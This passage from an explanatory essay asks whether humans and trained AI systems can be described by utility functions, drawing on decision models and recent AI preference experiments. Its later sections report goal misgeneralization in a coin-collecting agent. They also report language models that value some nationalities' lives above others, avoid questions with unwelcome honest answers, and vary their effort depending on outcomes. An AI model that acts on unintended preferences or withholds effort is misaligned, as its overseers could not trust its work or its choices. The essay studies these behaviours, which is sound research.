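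A simplified version shows how this works. An object moves around a grid of 25 squares, at each step going in one of four directions or staying put. If it is a device, it follows a table that lists one of these five moves for every square, and all tables are equally likely. If it is an agent, its goal is one of the 25 squares, and it chooses at random between the directions that bring it closer, then stays put when it arrives. The two explanations are equally likely at the start.

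Suppose the object starts in the bottom left corner, moves three squares right and three up, and then stays put. A random table would contain those seven moves with probability (1/5)⁷, or 1 in 78,125. An agent has the right goal with probability 1/25 and takes this route with probability 1/8, for a combined probability of 1 in 200. The object is about 390 times as likely to be an agent as a device. If it had instead kept circling a block of four squares, no goal could explain its path, and it would have to be a device.

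The result depends on which explanations we consider at the start. If we included a device that goes "three right, three up, then stop" and gave it a probability of 1 in 100, the object would be about twice as likely to be a device. To find out whether it was one, we could put the object down somewhere else and see whether it headed for the same square.

Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed another measure in "Measuring Goal-Directedness" (2024). They ask how much better we can predict an agent's choices if we assume that it tends to favour a particular utility function than if we guess at random. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse can see where it is. For a choice between two options, the score runs from 0 to 1 bit:

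| Mouse | How often it reaches the cheese | Score for wanting cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 100% | 1 |
| Usually goes to the cheese | 80% | 0.28 |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0 |

The third mouse would score 1 for wanting to be on the left. Under Shah's function, the twitching robot would likewise score 3 bits for its three movements, the maximum, as would any deterministic policy. The measure is therefore useful only if researchers limit the possible goals beforehand. MacDermott and colleagues let them do this by specifying what the utility may depend on, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

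MacDermott's co-author Tom Everitt and others followed this in 2025 with a test of language models. They measured what each model could do on the parts of a task, then checked whether it made full use of those abilities when given the whole task. Most of the models did not. Because the researchers chose the goal, they didn't have to guess it. But this kind of test measures how hard a model works towards a goal someone else set, so a model could do well without having any goals of its own.

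### Goals and mistakes

Even when an agent clearly has goals, it may be impossible to work out from its behaviour what they are. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in 2018 for agents that might be irrational in unknown ways. They divide an agent into a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into a policy. Many different pairs lead to the same policy. For a strong chess player, for example, they include:

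| What the player wants | How the player chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | Picks the best move for this goal |
| To lose | Picks the worst move for this goal |
| Nothing | Has a fixed habit for every position |
| To make exactly these moves | Picks the best move for this goal |

All four players make the same move in every position, so we couldn't tell them apart by watching more games. The last player is Shah's construction again.

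Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem. A person's habits can be calculated from a true account of their goals and mistakes, so the account "no goals, just these habits" needs to be only slightly longer than the true one. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the second row, also adds very little length. They conclude that we need assumptions we can't get from behaviour alone, for instance that people's regrets are usually a sign of mistakes.

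As with the two travellers, a forecaster needs to tell these accounts apart only if something inside the player changes. For instance, faster calculation should improve the play of someone who works out the best move for winning, but it wouldn't change a fixed habit. Someone building a machine to help the player needs to tell the accounts apart even if nothing changes, because a machine that relied on the second account would help the player lose.

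### What would settle it

For a particular kind of agent, researchers could settle whether the claim has content by fixing its terms before they look at the results. They would list the outcomes that the utility function may depend on, limit its length, and fit it to the agent's behaviour in some situations. They would then test how well it predicts the agent's behaviour in new situations, compared with a description of the policy that is no longer than the utility function. For the mouse, they could move the cheese or block a passage. If the utility function regularly predicts better, finding that the mouse maximises one is a discovery about the mouse. If the policy description predicts as well, the utility function is only another way of writing down the policy.

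Testing the claim that capable agents come to maximise utility would require making the same comparison across AI systems of increasing capability. If Grace is right that incoherent agents come under pressure to change, the utility function's advantage should generally grow with capability. Researchers could also train one set of systems on results alone and another partly on how they act. If the advantage grew only in the systems trained on results alone, that would suggest it comes from what developers choose to reward, not from greater capability alone.

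## Whether models of human choice translate into utility functions

Psychologists and economists have studied the steps behind human choices for decades. For choices between two options, they can translate some of those steps exactly into utility functions. The translations leave out some information, and we can often identify what is missing. For instance, they omit how long a person takes to decide, which can change what we should infer from the choice.

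### Evidence that builds up

Someone choosing between a salad and a pizza may think of one consideration after another, each moving them a little towards one dish. They choose once the balance has moved far enough. The best-known mathematical version of this idea is the drift-diffusion model. The balance starts at 0 and moves at an average speed v, called the drift, with random noise of size s. The person chooses option A if the balance reaches +a first, and option B if it reaches −a first. Researchers usually treat a high threshold a as a sign of caution, as in *Ambiguity preferences in intertemporal and risky choice*.

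To connect this model with utility, we assume that the drift is proportional to the difference in utility between the options:

v = k(u(A) − u(B)).

The chance that the person chooses A is then

1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²)),

where exp is the exponential function. This is the logit model, which economists commonly use for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. The match is exact if the balance starts midway between the thresholds and the thresholds stay the same whatever is on offer. These conditions come from *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*, which derives the logit formula as a special case of a more general model.

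Suppose that v = 0.5 and that a and s are both 1. The person chooses A 73% of the time and takes 0.92 units of time on average. We can then double either the threshold or the drift:

| Person | Drift | Threshold | Chance of choosing A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| More cautious | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| Stronger preference | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |

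An observer who sees only choices can't distinguish the last two people, and will conclude that both have twice the original utility gap. This is wrong about the cautious person, but the error is harmless if she is equally cautious about everything, because it doubles all her utility gaps and the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. But if she chooses cars more carefully than sandwiches, the observer will overestimate how much the differences between cars matter to her compared with the differences between sandwiches.

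Decision times solve this problem. If we count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the last two people both average 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Dividing this average by each person's mean decision time gives 0.25 for the cautious person and 1 for the other, and in this model the result always equals v/a. We can calculate va from the choices alone, and it is 1 for both people. Multiplying va by v/a gives v², so the drift, v, is 0.5 for the cautious person and 1 for the other.

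Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, base a method of estimating preferences on the same ratio. They tested it on an experiment in which people chose between rewards they would receive at different times. After fitting the model to 100 of each person's choices, they predicted another 40 with an average error rate of 6%. Using decision times gave more accurate predictions than using choices alone, and higher estimates of people's patience.

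### What decision times reveal

The logit model assumes that noise has a particular shape, and that assumption can determine what we conclude about someone's preferences. Suppose a man chooses x over y on 60% of occasions. He might still prefer y on average if his tastes fluctuate. For example, if x is better by 1 unit on the occasions when he chooses it, and y is better by 4 units on the other 40%, then y is better on average by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 unit.

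*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) points out that choices alone can't rule this out. It mentions a study in which researchers analysed the same data twice. When they assumed that noise was equally large in every choice, the data favoured rivals of expected utility theory. When they let the size of the noise vary, no rival did better than expected utility theory.

People generally decide faster when the difference between options is larger, so a man whose tastes fluctuated in this way would choose y quickly and x slowly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues base a test on this. For every time limit, they compare the share of his y choices made within the limit with the share of his x choices made within it. If the share for y is never more than 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times the share for x, he likes x at least as much as y, whatever shape the noise has.

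Response times also let us predict choices we have never seen. Suppose a woman is slow to choose coffee over tea but quick to choose coffee over cocoa. Tea is then probably closer than cocoa to coffee in her estimation, so she should choose tea over cocoa more often than not. This inference requires the noise to be symmetric, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that we have to compare particular percentiles of her response times rather than the averages. Which percentiles we compare depends on how often she chose coffee in each pair.

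The link between slow decisions and small differences turns up in many kinds of choice. In *Eye Movements in Strategic Choice*, people took longest over the two-player games in which their choices were most evenly divided. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* estimated how people liked to share points with someone else using only how long each decision took, not what they chose. Engineers who train AI systems on human preferences have also begun to use response times to measure how strong a preference is, for instance in *ResponseRank* (2025).

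But a slow choice doesn't always mean the options are close in value. Lee and Pezzulo (2026) note in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* that people are also slower and less predictable when they are unsure how much they value the options. Someone may hesitate over an unfamiliar dish they will end up liking far more than the alternative.

### From expected utility to decision field theory

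Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend's decision field theory (1993) is a more detailed account of where the drift comes from. They built it from expected utility theory in stages. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* summarises these stages using a choice between two gambles. Gamble A pays +200 if one event happens and −200 if another does. Gamble B pays −500 in the first case and +500 in the second.

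If the first event has a probability of 55%, A has an expected utility of 0.55 × 200 − 0.45 × 200 = 20 and B has one of −50, so an expected utility maximiser takes A. But suppose the person's attention wanders, and for a moment they give the first event a weight of only 45%. A is then worth −20 to them and B is worth 50, so they lean towards B. Their utilities haven't changed. The theory adds wandering attention and then five further features:

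| Stage | What it adds | When it reduces to the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expected utility | Starting point | |
| 2. Random | Attention to each event varies between occasions | Attention never varies |
| 3. Sequential | The person adds up several impressions until one option reaches a threshold | One impression is enough |
| 4. Random walk | Past experience gives one option a head start | There is no head start |
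| 5. Linear system | Early or late impressions count for more | All count equally |
| 6. Approach and avoidance | Consequences get more attention as the person gets closer to acting | Closeness has no effect |
| 7. Decision field theory | Each impression takes a certain time, which can vary | The time is fixed |

The last column translates back to expected utility. Each added feature has a setting that switches it off, and someone with every feature switched off chooses by expected utility. So we can say which interventions will make the expected utility model fail. For example, a tight deadline lowers the threshold, which gives the head start more influence, so the theory predicts that people short of time will stick with what they have.

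The theory doesn't explain everything that a utility function leaves out. As the essay points out, the 1993 version still treats the value of each payoff as fixed, so although it can account for a person who wavers over a job offer, it can't account for one who comes to want different things from a job.

### Prospect theory and the priority heuristic

Other models of human choice don't reduce to expected utility so neatly. The most influential is cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. Read as a series of steps, it goes like this:

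1. Treat each outcome as a gain or a loss compared with a reference point, such as one's present wealth.
2. Give a gain of x the value x^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Value losses in the same way but multiply them by a number λ, usually above 1, so that they hurt more than equal gains please.
3. Convert probabilities into decision weights. One common formula for the weight of a probability p is δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ), where a low γ means that differences in probability have little effect.
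4. Multiply each value by its weight, add up the results for each option and choose the highest total.

When an option has several possible gains, the best one gets the weight assigned to its probability. Each lower gain gets the weight assigned to the chance of doing at least that well, minus the weight assigned to the chance of doing better. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst.

The priority heuristic has no totals. For gambles with two possible gains, a person who follows it goes through these steps:

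1. Compare the smallest gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the better smallest gain.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the smallest gain. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the larger maximum gain.

Suppose someone can choose between $60 for certain and an 80% chance of $100. The smallest possible gains are $60 and $0, which differ by more than $10, so the priority heuristic predicts that the person takes the $60. Prospect theory, with the values α = 0.68, γ = 0.73 and δ = 0.99 from an earlier study, predicts that the person takes the gamble. The $100 has a value of about 22.9 and its 80% chance has a weight of about 0.73, for a total of about 17, while the certain $60 has a value of about 16.

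Although the two models disagree here, they may still be related over a large number of choices. Pachur, Suter and Hertwig (2017), in *How the twain can meet*, investigated this by simulating people who followed five simple rules. Each simulated person made 180 choices, and the researchers then fitted cumulative prospect theory to the results. For gambles with two outcomes, they found the following:

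| Rule | What decides the choice | γ (sensitivity to probability) | α (sensitivity to amounts) | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | The worst outcome | 0.11 | 0.93 | 91% |
| Maximax | The best outcome | 0.10 | 0.90 | 95% |
| Priority heuristic | The steps above | 0.17 | 0.82 | 73% |
| Least-likely | The chance of the worst outcome | 0.90 | 0.04 | 63% |
| Most-likely | The most likely outcome | 0.96 | 0.95 | 59% |

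None of these simulated people multiplied a value by a weight, but the fitted numbers still reflect something about how they chose. Those who ignored probabilities got a low γ, and those who decided by probabilities alone got a low α. Guessing would match about half the choices, so the translation works well for the top two rules and poorly for the bottom two.

The translation also depends on which gambles people face. Pachur and colleagues ran the priority heuristic on three more sets of problems. The value of γ was 0.30 when the smallest gains or losses settled 75% of the choices, 0.49 when they settled 50%, and 0.94 when they settled 25%, even though the rule was the same throughout. An economist who measured γ on one set and treated it as a lasting feature of the person would make wrong predictions about the others, much as Lucas's economists did when they relied on a line fitted to past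 inflation.

If we keep this in mind, the fitted numbers can still help us find out what a person is doing. Pachur and colleagues asked 80 students how much they would pay to avoid various side effects of a medicine, such as fever or memory loss. The students then chose between medicines with different risks of side effects, and between gambles that risked losing the equivalent sums of money. The fitted γ was 0.44 for money and 0.32 for medicines, and the rest of the pattern in the medical choices looked like minimax.

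The researchers then tested directly which strategy better fitted each student's choices. For money, expected value was the better fit for 91% of students and minimax for 5%. For medicines, it was 51% and 36%. A utility function fitted to the money choices would therefore have poorly predicted many of these students' choices between medicines, even though the researchers had matched the stakes.

Moscati may be right that people don't go through the steps of either model. *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice* (2012) tracked eye movements and found that people searched for information in ways that fitted neither the priority heuristic nor a step-by-step calculation of expected utility. Decision field theory did somewhat better, though it didn't account for all the findings. But a parameter can reflect what someone pays attention to without describing their steps. Pachur and colleagues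 mention an experiment in which people with a lower γ spent less time looking at probabilities.

### Comparing features instead of options

Sometimes a rule without utilities matches a utility model perfectly. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice* (Piantadosi and Hayden, 2015) starts with a person who maximises expected value. This person takes an 80% chance of $40, which has an expected value of $32, over a 50% chance of $60, which has an expected value of $30.

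Someone else compares the gambles one feature at a time and goes by whichever feature differs more as a percentage of its average. The probabilities differ by 30 points, which is 46% of their average, and the prizes differ by $20, which is 40% of theirs. This person therefore goes by probability and also takes gamble 2. If the first prize rises to $70, the prizes differ by 55% of their average, so the person goes by the prize and takes gamble 1. The expected value of gamble 1 is now $35, so the maximiser switches to it too.

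The two will agree about every pair of gambles of this kind. We can write the probabilities as P + p and P − p, where P is their average, and the prizes as R + r and R − r. The first gamble has the higher expected value if

(P + p)(R + r) > (P − p)(R − r).

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves pR + rP > 0, or p/P > −r/R. When one gamble has the better chance and the other the better prize, the better gamble is the one with the advantage on the feature where they differ proportionally more. When the same gamble is better on both features, comparing them on either feature gives the right answer.

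The result extends to other utility models, including parts of prospect theory. It requires an option's utility to be a sum of separate contributions from its features, or an increasing function of that sum. Products qualify because logarithms turn them into sums. With more than two features, the person adds up the differences between the options and checks whether the total is positive or negative.

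The proof also matters for the recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex. Piantadosi and Hayden simulated many choices and calculated the quantity that someone following the feature rule would use at the last step. This quantity correlated at 0.83 with the difference in expected value. A neuron that responded only to this quantity could look very much like one that compared values.

In a commentary with the same title as the paper, *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, Padoa-Schioppa (2015) objected that the rule can't handle a choice as simple as apple juice against orange juice, because one flavour can't be larger than another the way one probability can. He also gave the example of lottery tickets with different prices, where the utility is the probability times the prize, minus the cost, which isn't a sum of separate contributions.

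In *Response*, Piantadosi and Hayden (2015) answered that a person could look up each flavour's number in a mental table. They also rearranged the lottery case so that nobody has to calculate either ticket's utility. They conceded that the argument doesn't cover choices with no intermediate stage at which each feature gets its own number.

The algebra in the reply is correct, but it reintroduces part of what the original argument had removed. Consider the monkey that valued one drop of juice A as much as four drops of B. The feature rule predicts its choices if the table contains 4 for A and 1 for B. Offered one drop of A or three of B, the monkey finds a difference of 120% in flavour and 100% in amount, so it takes A. If the offer of B rises to six drops, the difference in amount is 143%, so it takes B. But the numbers in the table are the utilities of a single drop. The rearranged rule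 for lottery tickets also requires the person to multiply an average probability by an average prize. In both cases, the chooser doesn't work out the utility of a whole option but still uses a common scale.

We could distinguish the two methods by how long people take to choose. Suppose one gamble offers an 80% chance of $80 and the other a 40% chance of $40. Their expected values are $64 and $16, so someone who compares expected values should decide quickly. The probabilities and the prizes both differ by 67% of their averages, so someone who first works out which feature differs more should hesitate, even though the first gamble is better on both.

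### Adding a third option

Piantadosi and Hayden limit their proof to two options, and acknowledge that picking a single feature to compare three options at once can go wrong. This limit seems less serious because a person could compare two options, keep the winner and compare it with the third. Since each comparison agrees with expected value, the person would end up with the best of the three.

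A bigger problem is that people sometimes change their minds when a third option appears. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that an option becomes more popular when people can compare it with a similar but worse one. Suppose a shop sells one laptop for £900 with a 12-hour battery and another for £500 with a 6-hour battery. The shop then adds a third for £950 with an 11-hour battery. Hardly anyone should buy it, because the £900 laptop is cheaper and lasts longer. But some customers who would have chosen the £500 laptop may now buy the £900 one.

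No fixed utilities for the three laptops fit a customer who reliably switches this way, because the £500 laptop would need the higher utility before the change and the lower utility after it. Adding noise to the utilities doesn't help much. If 40% of customers originally bought the £900 laptop and 5% now buy the new one, the logit model predicts that the £900 laptop's share will fall to 38%. Even if customers' rankings vary at random from day to day, adding an option can't raise another option's share unless the options on offer influence the rankings.

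Utility models can accommodate other effects of a third option more easily. Suppose half of a town's commuters take a red bus and half drive, and the company then paints half of its buses blue. The logit model makes the absurd prediction that a third of commuters will take each color of bus and a third will drive. This error comes from how the logit model treats noise. A utility model in which each commuter likes red and blue buses equally on any given morning correctly predicts that half will still drive.

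Evidence accumulation can account for the laptop choices. In 2001, Robert Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend extended decision field theory to three or more options. In their model, each option lowers the others' balances, more strongly when the options are similar. The £950 laptop loses every comparison with the £900 one, so its balance becomes negative. An option with a negative balance raises the others' balances instead, and this mostly helps the £900 laptop because the two are similar. The model also predicts that the £900 laptop's advantage from this grows as people take longer to decide.

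We could keep the utility function by treating "the £900 laptop, with the £950 one beside it" as a separate option, as a philosopher might do for Maurice's holidays. But we would then need a new utility for every possible display, and could no longer predict what customers will do when the shop changes the display.

### Tests on thousands of choices

Most of these models come from experiments with a few dozen or a few hundred people. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published results from a much larger collection of choices between gambles, now known as Choices13k. According to *SimBench* (2025), which uses the data to test how well language models simulate people, 14,711 workers on an online platform took part. One question offered a choice between a machine that paid $26 with a 95% chance and lost $1 otherwise, and one that paid $21 with a 95% chance and $23 otherwise. The first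 machine pays more on average ($24.65 compared with $21.10), but anyone who followed the priority heuristic would take the second, because its worst outcome is much better.

*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used a computer search to find formulas that predict these choices, on 8,931 problems with about 50 choices each. The search rediscovered both expected utility theory and prospect theory. On the paper's measure of complexity, expected utility scored 14 and prospect theory 30. A version of prospect theory that the search found correctly predicted which gamble people preferred in 82.4% of problems. An earlier version, in which a neural network learned the shape of the curves, was correct in 82.33%, so the flexibility of a neural network seems to have added little to a short formula.

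The best formula, with a complexity of 38, gave each gamble a value much as prospect theory does, but then treated the two gambles differently when comparing them, concentrating on how far one was ahead. This gives some support to utility models in a broad sense, since values for whole options remained useful even though the search didn't require them. It gives less support to expected utility in particular, because the better formulas also distort the probabilities.

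Some of the remaining errors probably come from chance. If 52% of people in general prefer one gamble, a sample of 50 will have a majority for the other about a third of the time, and no formula could predict that. The figures also describe groups, and a formula that fits a group may fit few of its members, because people who follow different rules can produce a smooth average. Echenique and colleagues fitted each person separately and achieved a 6% error rate, but their participants chose between rewards at different times, so we can't compare that rate directly with the results for gambles.

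### Which questions each mapping can answer

A forecaster should choose between these translations according to what is likely to change:

| Translation | Questions it can answer | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Drift-diffusion to logit | How often will this person choose A? If we also have decision times, are they keener on A or just more careful? | What happens when a third option changes how they see the first two |
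| Decision field theory to expected utility | How will a deadline, a distraction or an old habit affect the choice? | Why the person's values change |
| Simple rules to prospect theory | Does this person ignore probabilities or amounts? | What they will choose from a very different set of gambles |
| Feature rule to expected value | Which of two options will they take? | Whether they work out the value of whole options |

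Only the first two have the mapping that the strictest form of Worley's condition requires, in which a known change in the mechanism corresponds to a known change in the utility model. If an online retailer adds a countdown clock to its checkout page, customers will probably lower their thresholds. In the logit model, this shrinks every utility gap by the same proportion, so the retailer can predict that customers will choose less consistently but keep the same favourites. If the clock also makes them start out leaning towards whatever is already in the basket, the logit formula no longer holds, and the retailer needs the fuller model to predict what they will buy.

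## Whether trained AI systems have utility functions

A traditional chess engine's scoring rule works as a utility function within chess, and anyone can find and change it in the code. The rule might count 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight and 9 for a queen. If a programmer lowers the queen's value from 9 to 2, we can predict that the engine will start trading its queen for a knight.

Developers build a language model by training a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict text, then training it further by rewarding answers they like. They don't write a utility function into it, so researchers have to look for any preferences it may have. In some ways this is easier than with a monkey, because they can ask a model the same question a thousand times, record its internal activity and alter any part of it.

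### The agent that ran past the coin

A network that pursues what the developers rewarded may earn no more reward during training than one that pursues something that usually occurred alongside it. In that case, the reward does not favour the first network over the second.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2022), using a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. Their agent got a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it.

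There was nothing wrong with the reward. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures like this one, in which a model departs from its training objective, from failures in which the objective isn't what the developers intended. In either case, we can't read an agent's utility function off its reward.

Moving the coin also doesn't show whether the agent has a goal at all. Its goal may be to reach the end of the level, or it may just have a habit of running right. We could test this by mirroring a level so that the end is on the left.

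### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

The best-known attempt to find utility functions in language models is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed pairs to 18 open and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked which outcome each model would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and always presented the outcomes in both orders, which gave them a probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

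They then fitted a random utility model, a close relative of the logit model. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model picks x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x 84% of the time. The researchers tested the fitted numbers on choices they had held back.

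The accuracy of these predictions rose steadily with model size, as did several other signs of coherence. A model that flipped a coin for each pair would have circular preferences in 25% of triples, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. The fitting procedure doesn't guarantee this, because the fitted utility gaps between outcomes depend on how consistently a model chooses, not on how it treats risk.

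Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

The most widely discussed results were about human lives. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility of saving N people of a given nationality closely followed a ln N + b, where a and b depend on the nationality. Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, saving one Japanese person would then have the same utility as saving ten Americans. That is roughly the exchange rate they report for GPT-4o.

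We could test whether the same curve also describes GPT-4o's choices under risk. Because ln 10 is halfway between ln 1 and ln 100, the model should be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and an even chance of saving 1 or 100. If it preferred the gamble, which saves 50.5 people on average, the curve would not be its utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, however well it fitted the choices without risk.

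These results strongly support the view that a utility function can summarise a model's choices. They also give some support to the view that coherence grows with capability, which Yudkowsky and Grace had argued for without such measurements.

### The missing third answer

When models had no strong preference, their answers often depended on the order of the options. GPT-4o tended to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues think this is how models express indifference when they have to pick an option. Averaging over both orders counts a constant "A" as an even split between the two options, and it made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

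*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) states a condition that helps to check this: two labels for the same alternative should be equally likely to be chosen. If we offer a model a kayak as option A and the same kayak as option B, and it picks A 90% of the time, it has a habit of favoring that letter. The habit is harmless if it disappears whenever the model has a real preference. If it doesn't, averaging over both orders hides an effect that a forecaster needs to know about, because a model at work usually sees its options once, in one order.

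Changes in wording seem to be less of a problem. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the same questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels, and in the middle of long software logs. The utilities stayed very similar.

Critics have objected more strongly to forcing models to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they preferred the options equally or that it depended. When asked to state their preferences, the models gave neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked models about different countries, both with and without a neutral option. Removing the option produced a ranking of countries, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found, and the paper concludes that the answers result largely from how researchers ask.

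A neutral answer violates the completeness axiom if the model can't compare the two outcomes, but not if it is indifferent between them. We could tell which is the case by making one outcome slightly better. Suppose a model is neutral between a kayak and a horse. If it is indifferent, it should prefer a kayak with $10 to the horse. If it prefers the kayak with $10 to the kayak alone but is still neutral between the kayak with $10 and the horse, no utility function fits all three answers.

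### Choices with consequences

A model can answer "A" without having to act on that choice, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. The models came from ten providers and ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. They were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors.

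The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues estimate that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. They argue that training rewards don't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. The models seem to have acquired preferences that nobody intended, as the runner in the coin game did.

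In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the forced-choice method with religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, the models again valued some nationalities and religions far above others.

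The researchers then told each model that it was entering a competition to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the promise. The researchers also tried other changes to the instructions:

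| Change to the instructions | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high instead of low | 51.2% |
| Added plea to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first figure comes from 8,400 pairs of entries and is indistinguishable from chance. The plea for effort improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best, and a promise could have improved it too. The models also took into account what would happen if they won, because they did worse work when the outcome was harmful.

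This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the fitted utilities are real states that motivate the models, but not for an economist who only wants to predict more forced choices.

Other kinds of behaviour do seem to follow preferences. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the link at the UK AI Security Institute in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but preferences had mixed or no effects on how well the models did tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models persisted for different lengths of time in a task that led to a donation, depending on who would receive it. Perhaps preferences affect what a model decides to do, including whether to carry on, more than how well it does it. That would also fit the results from Wang and colleagues.

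Preferences can also fail to carry over from one kind of decision to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard preference questions with their play in strategic games. The models' answers implied much more concern for the environment and for the other player's payoff than their choices in the games did.

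### Five grades of outcome

The low rate of circular preferences could arise even if the model ranks outcomes only coarsely. Suppose a model sorts 500 outcomes into five grades of 100 and always prefers the higher grade. Between two outcomes of the same grade, it has a fixed but arbitrary favourite. A cycle can then occur only when all three outcomes are in the same grade. About 3.9% of triples meet this condition, and a quarter of those will be circular, so the overall rate is just under 1%. Fitted utilities would also predict about 90% of the model's choices between randomly chosen outcomes, even though its preferences within each grade follow no consistent order.

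Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a test that such a model would probably fail. They took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For example, a new medicine might relieve a disease slightly, mostly or completely. They compared all seven versions with each of 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a more effective medicine over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a less effective one.

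Across 16 set-ups, only 59.5% of these comparisons had no reversals, meaning choices that moved the wrong way. This is a strict standard, because a single reversal anywhere in the seven versions counted as a failure. If reversals were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, about 8% of steps would be reversals. The reversals were not due to confusion about the statements, since the models correctly judged which version was better in 97.3% of direct comparisons between two versions.

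Coherence did not consistently increase with size:

| Model | Never moved the wrong way, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Letting a model reason before answering helped every version of GPT-5.4, and made more difference than moving to a larger version, but it didn't help GLM-4.5. Models did best on statements about lives and species, and worst on religion and personal freedom, where their training text presumably contains the most disagreement.

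Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that preferences became stronger and less often circular as capability increased. Both results may be right, because as a model becomes more decisive about outcomes that are far apart, its preferences will be circular less often, even if it still muddles outcomes that are close together. The view that capable agents come to maximise utility therefore has good support for coarse preferences and much less for fine ones. A single ranking may also be the wrong kind of description, since *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings predict a model's preferences better than one.

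### Whether capable models fail at random

Hägele and colleagues measured a different kind of coherence. A model may make the same mistake every time, as if pursuing the wrong goal, or a different one each time. They split the error into bias (the consistent part) and variance (the part that changes between attempts). They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

Suppose a model writes code that passes a certain test in a fraction p of attempts. If we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so variance's share is simply p:

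| Attempts that pass | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

On a single test, the model that is better at programming automatically counts as more incoherent. This need not happen over many tests, because a model that always passes some and always fails the others has no variance.

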